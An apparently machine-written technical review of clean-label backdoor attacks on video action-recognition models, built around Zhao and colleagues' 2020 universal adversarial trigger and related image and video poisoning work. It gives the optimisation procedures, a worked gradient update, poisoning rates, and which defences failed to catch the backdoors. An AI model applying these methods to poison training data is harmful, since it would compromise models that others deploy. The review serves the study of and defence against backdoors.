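# Clean-label backdoor attacks on video recognition models and Fudan's research on backdoor attacks

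## What is a clean-label backdoor, and who are the researchers?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except when a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in the input. This pattern is called the trigger, and the target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give any input that contains it. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker alters some of the training data, and the model learns the backdoor from it without any change to its code. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels. An altered picture of a bird is still labeled as a bird, for example, so a person checking the data would not see a wrong label.

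In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) published what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on models that recognize actions in video. Researchers had been studying backdoors in neural networks for about three years, almost always with still images. Zhao, Ma and colleagues built on two earlier attacks on image classifiers, one that used false labels and one that used correct ones.

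### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in an image, or a stack of video frames, as a list of pixel values and puts out one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training starts from examples with known labels. A loss function L measures how far the prediction for an example x lies from its label y, and the training procedure searches for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n examples small:

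θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

In practice, the computer takes a small random batch of examples, uses the gradient to find which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss on that batch, shifts the weights a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure favors the meaningful features of a picture. If a speck in the corner predicts the label, weights that respond to the speck lower the loss just as well as weights that respond to a beak.

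In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack. They imagined a user who pays an outside company to train a model and then checks only its accuracy on images held back for testing. The dishonest trainer copies some randomly chosen training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them false labels, which makes this a poison-label attack. On handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tested the single pixel on all 90 combinations of a real digit and a false label. The error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger.

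They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored models labeled between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on normal signs was 90.0% for the model without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

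A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly at test time so that a cleanly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker normally computes this change, called an adversarial perturbation, from a model's gradients. Other researchers had already designed stickers that made a cleanly trained network misread stop signs, but they had to search for patterns that exploited the network's existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker can use any sticker, because training has taught the network to respond to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, distinguishes the two attacks by when the attacker acts. A backdoor attacker plants the fault during training and triggers it at test time, whereas someone making adversarial examples acts only at test time. The 2020 video attack fits this distinction less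 neatly, because its trigger is itself a patch computed from a cleanly trained model.

The attacker doesn't need to run the training, either. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the builders of large datasets gather material from anonymous sources on the web, so an outsider can sometimes insert an altered example by posting it where a data-collecting program will find it. This attacker has much less control than the one in *BadNets*, who could change the training settings as well as the data. Clean-label attacks assume a similar level of control to the outsider's.

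### Success rates and poisoning rates

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. Inputs from the target class are excluded because classifying them correctly doesn't show that the trigger worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both figures to be high, since a model with poor clean accuracy would not be used.

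Papers use two measures of how much data the attacker altered. The in-class poisoning rate is the share of the target class's training examples that the attacker altered, and the overall poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set. For example, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on UCF-101, a collection of short videos sorted into 101 kinds of human action. They altered 30 of the 101 training videos in the class "ApplyEyeMakeup" (the match with the number of classes is a coincidence). The in-class rate is 30/101, or about 30%. The class makes up only about a hundredth of the training set, so the overall rate is about 0.3%.

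The gap between the in-class and overall poisoning rates depends on the number of classes. An in-class rate of 30% comes to 3% overall on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equal classes, and to about 0.6% on HMDB-51, a video set with 51 classes. A clean-label attacker can alter only examples that belong to the target class, which limits the overall rate to 10% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 1% on UCF-101, while a poison-label attacker can alter examples from any class. At an overall rate of 0.3% on UCF-101, someone inspecting videos at random would rarely find a poisoned one, even though nearly a third of the training examples in the target class are poisoned.

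### Why correct labels make the attack harder

The false labels that make a poison-label attack effective are also its main weakness, because they can easily expose it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They then used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images had a trigger and a false label. About 20 of the poisoned images, all plainly mislabeled, were among the 300 or so with the highest loss, meaning those to whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. Finding just a few such images is enough to make a person suspect the whole dataset.

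An attacker can avoid false labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, but this hardly works because the model can learn the class from the images' real content and ignore the trigger. If a photograph of a horse has a checkerboard in the corner and the false label "bird", nothing about the horse explains the label, so the easiest way to lower the loss on that example is to connect the checkerboard with "bird". If the photograph shows a bird and has the correct label, the wings and beak already predict "bird", as they do in thousands of other photographs, so the loss falls to almost nothing without any help from the checkerboard.

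When Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes, even when they poisoned 25% of the images in a class (1,250 images). With false labels, 75 images had been enough to plant a backdoor.

### The label-consistent attack

They solved this by making the real content of the poisoned images hard for the model to use, so that the trigger became the easiest remaining clue to the label. Gradient-based training helps the attacker because examples the model gets wrong produce larger gradients and so affect the weights more than examples it already gets right.

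The attacker chooses a target class and takes some of its training images. The attacker must then alter each image so that it is harder for a model to classify but still matches its label to a human viewer. Turner and colleagues found two ways to do this.

One way uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a model that turns a short list of numbers (a point in its "latent space") into a realistic picture. Points that are close together give similar pictures. The attacker takes a photograph of a frog and searches for the point whose picture most closely matches it, then does the same for a photograph from another class, such as a horse. The attacker then uses the GAN to generate a picture from a point partway between the two, starting from the frog. Turner and colleagues went a fifth of the way. The resulting picture is slightly blurred and looks slightly wrong, but it still passes for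 a frog.

The other way is an adversarial perturbation, used here to disturb training instead of testing. The attacker takes a separate classifier, already trained, and looks for the altered image x′ near the original x on which that classifier does worst:

maximize L(x′, y, θ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The search changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit ε. The victim's model does not exist yet, so the attacker cannot see it, but perturbations that mislead one network tend to mislead others too. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If that change is spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about five.

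After either treatment, the attacker adds the trigger to the image and returns the image to the training set under its correct label. The trigger was originally a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner. The victim trains the model as usual. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to an ordinary image of any other class.

With the bounded perturbation and 75 altered images (1.5% of the class, 0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the ten classes. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 87%, or 92% when training included random crops and flips. It fell only when the attacker altered every image in the target class, because the model then relied completely on the trigger and failed to recognize the class without it.

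Perturbations worked better than the GAN, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed larger changes. They suggest that the GAN's blurry images contain few strong features, so a model needs only a weak link between trigger and label to classify them correctly. That link would then be too weak to outweigh the features of a sharp truck photograph when the attacker adds the trigger at test time. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training, as it will at test time. Consistent with this explanation, a little random noise on the poisoned images generally helped the attack, while noise heavy enough to wipe out their content ruined it.

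Turner and colleagues found more direct evidence that the attack works through the intended mechanism. They tracked the loss on the poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without it, the loss stayed high until the end of training, so the model had never properly learned those images from their content.

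A correctly labeled bird with a checkerboard in the corner still looks odd, so they made the trigger fainter by shifting the pixel values by 16 instead of replacing them. Because random crops and flips had made the one-corner trigger almost useless, they repeated it in all four corners. This version needed at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker can also use the faint trigger in training and the full one in testing. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full one succeeded almost always.

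These results are strong, but the test conditions favored the attacker. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 × 32 pixels, each class has 5,000 training images, and in the main experiments the attacker knew the victim's model design. The attack was less effective when the attacker used a different model design and a different source of images, though it still worked much better than the trigger alone. The claim that the labels remained believable is based on the researchers' own inspection of the images. This was the attack that the researchers behind the 2020 video work needed to outperform.

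### The researchers

Shihao Zhao, Jingjing Chen and Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the paper with Xingjun Ma, Xiang Zheng and James Bailey of the University of Melbourne. Jiang, Chen and Ma later developed related attacks, defenses and benchmarks with a changing set of regular co-authors. Earlier, in 2019, Yu-Gang Jiang, Ma and Bailey had published a method with Linxi Jiang and Shaoxiang Chen for making adversarial examples against video classifiers without access to the models' internals.

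In August 2021, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) published a method for making small models resist adversarial examples in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. Zhao and Jiang were still at Fudan, and Ma, a co-author, was at Deakin University in Australia. Ma spent about a year and a half there as a lecturer before joining Fudan, most likely in 2022, since Ma still gave the Deakin address in October 2021. Ma has also kept a tie to the University of Melbourne, which lists Ma, under the first name Daniel, as an honorary fellow with publications up to 2026. Jiang, Ma and Wu (2025) also wrote a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, on attacks on data and models and the defenses against them.

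"Fudan's research" is therefore a loose label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, October 2021) presented one of the group's best-known defenses, but it lists addresses at Xidian University, the University of Copenhagen, the University of Illinois, Sony AI and Deakin, and none at Fudan. Of the three central researchers, only Ma took part. The first author, Yige Li, became one of the group's regular co-authors. *Xingjun Ma*, a page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists Li as a co-author with both Ma and Jiang on backdoors with several triggers, and with Ma but neither Jiang nor Chen on BackdoorLLM, a 2024 benchmark for language models.

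## Why did image backdoor attacks fail on video?

On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack could plant a backdoor with as few as 75 altered images. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on UCF-101, only 1.1% of the test videos with the trigger were classified as the target class, about what random guessing among 101 classes would give. They blamed four "strict conditions". Three come with the data: more input dimensions, high resolution, and many classes with few examples each. The fourth, correct labels, is the attacker's choice.

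### Video datasets and models

Zhao and colleagues used UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which cover everyday actions such as biking, punching and brushing hair. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13,320 clips in UCF-101 and 7,000 in HMDB-51. That is roughly 130 to 140 clips per class, including test clips, compared with 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10.

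Zhao and colleagues attacked two kinds of model. One, I3D (Inflated 3D ConvNet), adapts an image network to video. An image network slides small two-dimensional filters across a picture. I3D extends these filters through time, so that each one covers a patch of the picture over several successive frames and can respond to movement. They started from a copy already trained on Kinetics-400, a larger collection of action videos, and trained it further on 64 frames from each clip.

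The other model, CNN+LSTM, handles space and time separately. An image network turns each frame into a list of features, and an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, combines the lists into a prediction. Zhao and colleagues used every fifth frame and trained only the LSTM, keeping the image network, a ResNet50 trained on photographs, fixed. Without any attack, I3D classified 91.5% of test clips correctly on UCF-101 and 63.4% on HMDB-51, compared with 76.6% and 45.3% for CNN+LSTM. Both models took frames of 224 × 224 pixels.

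### Why each condition should weaken a trigger

Zhao and colleagues explain only how correct labels hinder the attacks. With correct labels, the trigger is so weakly associated with the target class that the network's convolutional layers may filter it out as irrelevant. For the other conditions, the likely reasons follow from how training works.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, while a 224 × 224 video frame has 150,528 and 64 such frames have about 9.6 million. A 3 × 3 pattern covers almost 1% of the CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.02% of the video frame. The attacker can enlarge the trigger to cover the same share of the frame, but the rest of the frame still contains much more detail from which a network can learn the class. The network can also learn the class from movement, and a static pattern in the corner does not activate filters that respond to motion.

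When a dataset has many small classes, poisoning one class puts the trigger in only a small share of the training examples. At the same poisoning rate within the target class, the overall rate on UCF-101 is about a tenth of that on CIFAR-10, so nearly all weight updates come from examples without the trigger. At test time, the trigger must also outweigh the evidence for any of 100 other classes, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

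### The test on five datasets

To check this, Zhao and colleagues ran the label-consistent attack on five datasets. They attacked a ResNet50 on still images and an I3D on videos. The target was the first class in alphabetical order. They altered 30% of that class and used a trigger that covered 1% of the image. VOC2012-10, drawn from a collection of object photographs, and UCF-10, drawn from UCF-101, each contain ten randomly chosen classes. The counts of poisoned examples below follow from the 30% rate and the class sizes.

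| Dataset | Conditions present besides correct labels | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1,500 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Many classes, few examples each | 150 | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | High resolution | About 120 | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | Video | About 30 | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | All three | 30 | 1.1% |

Each of the three datasets in the middle is meant to add one condition to CIFAR-10. (Zhao and colleagues count UCF-10 as low resolution, presumably because they shrank its frames.) Taken at face value, the results show that high resolution lowered the attack's success rate the most, by 53 percentage points, compared with 34.5 for many small classes and 31 for video. With video as the only added condition, the image attack still succeeded on nearly half of all test videos, so it only partly failed.

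These differences are hard to interpret because the datasets differ in more than the condition named. Moving from CIFAR-10 to VOC2012-10 changes the resolution, but it also changes the subject matter and cuts the number of poisoned images by more than 90%. Zhao and colleagues don't count VOC2012-10 as having few examples per class, yet later in the same paper they call VOC2012 a "sparse dataset", with around 400 images per class. Some of the damage they attribute to resolution may come from the shortage of examples. Moving to UCF-10 also changes the network, from a ResNet50 to an I3D model already trained to recognize actions.

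UCF-10 and UCF-101 offer the closest comparison. They use the same source of videos and the same network, and the attacker poisons about 30 videos in each, but the attack's success rate falls from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. The time dimension can't explain that fall, since both datasets consist of video. The remaining possible causes are the frame size, the larger number of classes, the drop in the overall poisoning rate from 3% to 0.3%, and perhaps the choice of target class.

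The failure on the full UCF-101 is well established, at least for this attack. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with ten different target classes, and it never succeeded more than 3.8% of the time. It still failed when they enlarged the trigger to 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the frame. The cause is less certain. The test didn't vary one of the four conditions, the use of correct labels, so it doesn't show how the same trigger would have done if any of the five datasets had false ones.

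### Image triggers with false labels

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the missing kind of experiment. They called the 2020 result "disappointing" and argued that it had held back research on video backdoors, although it came only from tests with visible patches and correct labels.

Hammoud and colleagues assume a much more powerful attacker than Zhao and colleagues do. As in *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model for the victim and can alter anything in the training set. Hammoud and colleagues put a trigger on 10% of all the training videos and changed their labels to the target class. They also wrongly attribute this outsourced-training scenario to Zhao and colleagues. In the 2020 paper, the attacker knows the network's design and can access the training data, but can only put altered videos into the training set and doesn't control the training.

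They adapted five triggers from image attacks: a patch, a faint second image blended into the frame, a wave pattern laid over it, a slight warp, and a change to some of the frame's spatial frequencies. They applied each one both "statically", with the same trigger in every frame, and "dynamically", for example by moving the patch from frame to frame. They attacked I3D models pretrained on Kinetics-400, using the datasets UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions also recognizable by sound.

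On UCF-101, all five static triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time. The lowest success rate on any dataset was 86.7%, for the blended image on HMDB-51, and the dynamic version raised that to 96.0%. Clean accuracy on UCF-101 was 93.95% without an attack and between 93.95% and 94.29% with the static triggers. The attacks that Hammoud and colleagues repeated on two other video networks, SlowFast and TSM, succeeded at least 97.8% of the time.

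They also tried triggers that look like ordinary video faults. A lag of two or three frames, a compression glitch and motion blur all succeeded more than 97% of the time. These were also harder to detect. Activation clustering, a defense that looks for poisoned examples as a separate group in the network's internal activity, found about a third of the videos with the patch, wave or frequency trigger. It found none of those with lag or blur, and wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of clean videos. Another defense, which removes the neurons least active on clean data, ruined the model's accuracy on clean videos before it removed the backdoor.

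When a model used both picture and sound, the attack's success depended on how the model combined them. If a single classifier worked on the features of both, a trigger in the picture or the sound alone succeeded at least 92% of the time. If separate picture and sound models each made a prediction and the system added up the results, an attack with one poisoned model succeeded only 63% to 78% of the time.

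### Do the two papers conflict?

Hammoud and colleagues say their findings contradict the 2020 conclusion. The findings do contradict its broadest wording, that existing image attacks are "far less effective on videos". But the researchers ran no clean-label experiment, so they did not test the narrower finding about the label-consistent attack.

The most direct comparison between the two papers is a fixed patch used against I3D on UCF-101, which succeeded 1.1% of the time in the clean-label paper and 99.6% of the time in Hammoud and colleagues' paper. Hammoud and colleagues relabeled the videos they poisoned, which made up 10% of the training set. That share was about 33 times as large as in the clean-label paper, and far more than a clean-label attacker could reach on UCF-101. Videos with the trigger outnumbered the genuine members of the target class by roughly ten to one. Anyone who looked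 through that class would notice, but in this scenario the victim never sees the altered data.

The comparison does show that large frames, many frames and 101 classes don't by themselves stop a network from learning a patch. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2024), a patch in just one of a clip's 32 frames achieved a 92.6% success rate on UCF-101. With a single frame, the success rate fell to 69.8% for the warping trigger and 3.5% for the frequency trigger. Hammoud and colleagues normally put the trigger in every frame of the clips that the model received. A real system might skip the frames that contain it or crop out the corner where it appears.

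It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the labels and how much from the amount of poisoned data. The Pennsylvania State University team, Li and colleagues, varied the overall poisoning rate on UCF-101 while using false labels throughout. With 5% of the data poisoned, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of four networks. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded about 80% of the time on one network, and the other three hardly learned the backdoor. Their trigger was a faint disturbance spread across the whole video, so the figures may not apply to a visible patch. Still, they suggest that a video attack can fail when too little of the data is poisoned, even if the labels are false.

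### An earlier video backdoor

Before the 2020 paper came out, *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection* (Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues, 2019) had already compared false and correct labels with the same trigger and video model. The attack targeted a system that protects face recognition. An impostor may try to log in by holding up a phone that plays a video of the real user, and the system has to tell this replay from a live person. The attacker wants the system to accept the replay as live.

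A patch in the corner is a poor trigger here, because the camera films the phone at an angle and the system then crops the face. Bhalerao and colleagues made the brightness of the whole picture rise and fall instead. They multiplied every pixel in frame j by

(1 − Δ) + Δ sin(2πωj / FPS)

where Δ sets the strength of the flicker, ω is its frequency in cycles per second and FPS is the number of frames per second. With Δ = 0.1, the brightness swings between 80% and 100% of its original level. Rotating, stretching or shrinking the picture leaves this rhythm intact, and in simulations such changes did not reduce the attack's success. The victim was a small network that combined three-dimensional filters with an LSTM and judged 12 frames of 64 × 64 pixels at a time. The data came from 1,300 clips of 50 people.

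With false labels, poisoning as little as 3% of the replayed clips was enough for a successful attack, provided the flicker was stronger at test time than in training. With correct labels, Bhalerao and colleagues had to alter at least 20% of the live clips to see any real effect. Their best success rate, just over 50%, required altering half of them. Even that figure overstates the attack's effect, because a strong flicker sometimes fooled a model trained on clean data. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) wrote in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* that the 2019 attack, which Tondi and Barni had worked on, does not work with correct labels unless the attacker poisons more than half of the live videos and makes the flicker very visible.

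This is better evidence for the effect of correct labels on video than anything in the 2020 test, because the data, the network and the type of trigger stayed the same. The task had only two classes and small frames, so correct labels can evidently severely weaken a video attack even without high resolution or many classes.

The luminance attack also undercuts a claim in the 2020 paper. Zhao and colleagues, who don't cite that attack, wrote that to the best of their knowledge theirs was "the first work on video backdoor attacks". The accepted manuscript on the luminance attack is dated August 28, 2019, and Bhalerao and colleagues had put their conference slides online by September 25. They claimed theirs was the first backdoor attack on a detection system that works with video signals, and noted that earlier attacks on self-driving cars had ignored the time dimension.

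The claim is better supported for action recognition, where Hammoud and colleagues knew of no work earlier than the 2020 paper. Bhalerao and colleagues had tested only a two-class model and said they would need to test their method on a video problem with many classes to see whether it generalized.

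## How does the universal adversarial trigger work?

Zhao and colleagues kept the general plan of the label-consistent attack, which makes the poisoned examples hard to classify and then adds a trigger. But they replaced the fixed pattern in the corner with a "universal adversarial trigger", a patch they computed from a cleanly trained model. The patch is universal because it has to push videos from every other class toward the target class, and adversarial because they found it with the gradient methods used to produce adversarial examples.

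### What the attacker knows and can change

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim model's architecture, has access to the training data and can insert a few altered videos, but knows nothing else about the training and cannot change it. In Turner and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker also knew the training procedure.

The attacker alters only videos from the target class, but computing the patch also requires videos from all the other classes and a model trained on the whole dataset. These are easy to get if the victim uses a public dataset such as UCF-101, but much harder to get for someone who adds a few clips to a private collection. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, a later clean-label attack on images, give the example of a face recognition system whose users each supply their own photographs. A malicious user can alter their own photographs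 but doesn't see anyone else's.

In the experiments, the attacker's model was very similar to the victim's. Zhao and colleagues computed each patch on a clean model with the victim's architecture, trained on the same dataset. For I3D, both models apparently also started from the same Kinetics-400 weights, an overlap the threat model does not assume.

### Optimizing the patch

The attacker starts by training a clean model F. After that, F's weights stay fixed and only the patch changes. A mask m marks the patch's position, with the value 1 inside a small square in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else. If x is the original video and t is the patch, the patched video is

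x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

with the multiplication done separately for each pixel. Outside the square, the formula gives the original video. Inside it, the patch completely replaces what was there.

The attacker pastes the patch onto videos from all the other classes, treats the target class as their correct label, and looks for the patch that makes the loss as small as possible:

minimize over t: Σᵢ [ −(1/l) Σⱼ yⱼ log hⱼ(x̃ᵢ) ]

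Here i runs over the training videos from the other classes, j runs over the l classes, and hⱼ(x̃ᵢ) is the probability that F gives to class j. Since yⱼ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest, each video adds −(1/l) times the logarithm of the target class's probability. This term is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The attacker uses the false labels only in this calculation and never gives them to the victim.

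The search begins with random values in the square. At each step, the attacker picks a small batch of videos at random, pastes in the current patch, calculates the gradient δ of the loss with respect to the patch, and updates the patch:

t ← t − α · sign(δ)

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every color value in the patch moves by the same amount, α, however strongly it affects the loss. Each batch starts from the patch produced by the previous one, so the patch gradually builds up changes that work on many different videos.

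Fudan University also patented the method in the United States. *System and Method for Video Backdoor Attack* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a step size of α = 1 and 2,000 steps with ten videos each, or 20,000 random draws, which is more than the number of clips in UCF-101. A step size of 1 makes sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The published algorithm has no rule for keeping the patch within that range, though a working program would need one.

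### One update worked by hand

Suppose there are only two classes and the patch has only two values, t₁ = 120 and t₂ = 200. Suppose also that the model decides between the classes with a simple score:

s = −2.4 + 0.02t₁ − 0.01t₂

The −2.4 is the evidence from the rest of the video, which shows some other action. The score is −2.0, so the probability of the target class is 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. The loss is −log(0.119) = 2.13. This leaves out the constant 1/l, which doesn't affect any signs.

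Raising t₁ by one would lower the loss by about 0.018, and raising t₂ by one would increase it by about 0.009. The gradient is therefore (−0.018, +0.009), and its signs are (−1, +1). With α = 1, the update raises t₁ to 121 and lowers t₂ to 199. The score is now −1.97, the probability of the target class is 12.2%, and the loss is 2.10. After 67 such steps, the probability would pass 50%. In a real network the slopes change as the patch changes, so the attacker recalculates the gradient at every step.

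The attack adds up the gradients from all the videos in a batch. If three videos have gradients of −0.018, −0.004 and +0.010 for the same color value, the sum is −0.012 and the value goes up by one. This makes the patch slightly worse on the third video but better on the batch as a whole.

### A patch that changes from frame to frame

Every video gets the same patch, but the patch changes from frame to frame, like a tiny video clip. In most of the experiments it measured 20 × 20 pixels, which gave the attacker 76,800 color values to adjust over the 64 frames that I3D receives. Unlike the fixed pattern in the label-consistent attack, the patch can contain changes over time, which I3D's filters can detect.

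A 20 × 20 patch covers 400 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 frame, or 0.8%. (The patent gives the share for a 16 × 16 patch as 0.0051%, but the correct figure is about 0.51%.) The patch is still visible, and *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), which proposes a different image attack, criticizes it as easy for a person to spot.

### Weakening the videos' own content

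Before adding the patch to the training videos, the attacker makes their real content less useful to the model. The attacker picks some of the target class's videos at random and searches for a separate perturbation η for each one:

maximize L(x + η) subject to ‖η‖∞ < ε

The condition means that no color value may change by ε or more. The patent sets ε to 16, about 6% of the range from 0 to 255. The search works as in the label-consistent attack, and the gradients again come from the clean model F.

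Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of the loss L. The "uniform" version makes the model unsure of everything:

L = (1/l) Σⱼ (1/l) log hⱼ

This loss is highest when F gives all classes the same probability. Suppose there are four classes, and F gives a video's correct class a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The average logarithm of the four probabilities is −3.46. If the perturbation brings all four to 25%, the average rises to −1.39, its maximum. Zhao and colleagues expected the perturbed video to lose its strong natural features, so that the model would respond more to the patch.

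The "targeted" version is

L = −(1/l) Σⱼ yⱼ log hⱼ

where y marks the video's own class, which is also the attack's target class. Maximizing this loss lowers the probability of the correct class, and it doesn't matter which class gains. If F's probability for the correct class falls from 97% to 2%, the loss rises from 0.03 to 3.91 (again without the constant), whether the other 98% goes mainly to "Biking" or to "Punch".

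In research on adversarial examples, a "targeted" attack normally steers the model toward a particular wrong class, so its loss has to specify that class. The "targeted" loss in the 2020 paper is untargeted by this definition, because it pushes a video away from its own class and toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Zhao and colleagues observed that the model often switched to another class with high confidence, which is consistent with the formula. The patent's claims include the same loss under the same name, so the wording was not a one-time slip.

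The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the perturbations. Its overview describes them as pointing "towards the target class", which would make the videos easier to recognize and defeat the perturbations' purpose. In the equations and the rest of the explanation, they point away from that class.

As written, the "targeted" loss is the same one that Turner and colleagues maximized. Zhao and colleagues used this version for fairness in their main comparison with the label-consistent attack. The two attacks in that comparison therefore weaken the videos in the same way and differ mainly in the patch.

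Turner and colleagues' explanation of why perturbed images worked better than blurred ones implies that the "targeted" version should work better than the "uniform" one, since it adds strong features of a wrong class. On video, the "targeted" version did better on UCF-101, but the "uniform" one did very slightly better on HMDB-51.

### Poisoning the data and using the trigger

The attacker then pastes the patch onto the perturbed videos and returns them to the training set with their correct labels. Because the patch goes on last, the perturbation doesn't distort it. The victim trains a model on the whole set in the usual way.

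At test time, the attacker can paste the same patch onto any number of videos from other classes. The attacker adds no perturbation to these videos, since their content no longer needs to be hard to learn. The attacker has to compute a new patch for each target class.

### Why the model should learn this patch

Zhao and colleagues argue that their patch competes better with the real content of the target class because it contains information that matches what the model has learned about that class. They call the patch the foundation of their method, and the perturbations add to its effect.

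The attacker built the patch from changes that raised the target class's probability in the clean model F, so the patch activates the features that F uses to recognize that class. A victim who trains a network with the same design on nearly the same data will probably end up with similar features. The victim's model then has little to learn about the patch, because it responds with features it already needs for the class. An arbitrary checkerboard doesn't specifically activate these features, so the model would have to learn a new response to it from about 30 videos, and perturbing the videos' content may not be enough to make it do so.

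The patch doesn't need to look like the target class to a person. *Positive Triggers* cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, which traced adversarial perturbations to patterns in the data that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. A patch for "ApplyEyeMakeup" can therefore look like colored noise and still contain patterns that occur in videos of people putting on eye makeup.

*Universal Soldier* (2023), a study of backdoor detection, offers some direct support. In a simplified test, the researchers optimized perturbations toward each class of a backdoored image model. The perturbations tended to take on the distinctive features of the class when it had no backdoor, and features of the trigger when it did. These perturbations could cover the whole image, however, so the test doesn't show how many of a class's features can fit into 0.8% of a video frame.

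If the patch shares features with the target class, the clean videos in that class should also help the attacker. *FFCBA* (2025), which describes a clean-label attack with a separate trigger for each class, designs its triggers on this principle. A trigger that correlates with the natural features of its class gets stronger as the model learns from unaltered examples, so the attacker needs to poison fewer of them. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues' attack almost completely failed when they poisoned every video in the target class. They suspected that, without clean videos, the model never learned the original features that the patch imitated.

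The strongest evidence that a class-related trigger is easier to learn comes from work on images. Zeng and colleagues blamed the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks on triggers that had nothing to do with the target class. They called the existing triggers arbitrary, although Zhao and colleagues had optimized theirs two years earlier. Zeng and colleagues used a faint pattern over the whole image, which they optimized to make a model more confident about images that already belonged to the target class. Zhao and colleagues had instead optimized their trigger on videos from all the other classes.

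| Dataset | Poisoned images | Label-consistent attack | Zeng and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 3.2% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 1.7% | 85.8% |

PubFig is the most relevant of these datasets to the video attack. It has 83 classes with an average of 150 images each, and the images are 224 × 224 pixels. It therefore meets all the "strict conditions" from the 2020 paper except video. Zeng and colleagues think their trigger did especially well on PubFig partly because faces vary less than ordinary objects. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they also made the trigger three times stronger at test time.

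Their attacker didn't need the full training set, either. They trained a substitute model on images from a different dataset, then briefly on the target class, and used it to compute the trigger. An attacker can therefore make a class-related trigger with much less access than the 2020 threat model assumes, at least for images.

A trigger doesn't have to resemble the target class, though. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, designed one without any training images or model. They looked for the pattern δ that stands out most from the normal variation in photographs, which means maximizing

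δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ describes how pixel values in natural images vary together. They didn't measure Σ. They assumed only that neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and under that assumption the best pattern is a checkerboard that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel. With changes of at most 10 out of 255, poisoning 20 images in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of up to 95.7%.

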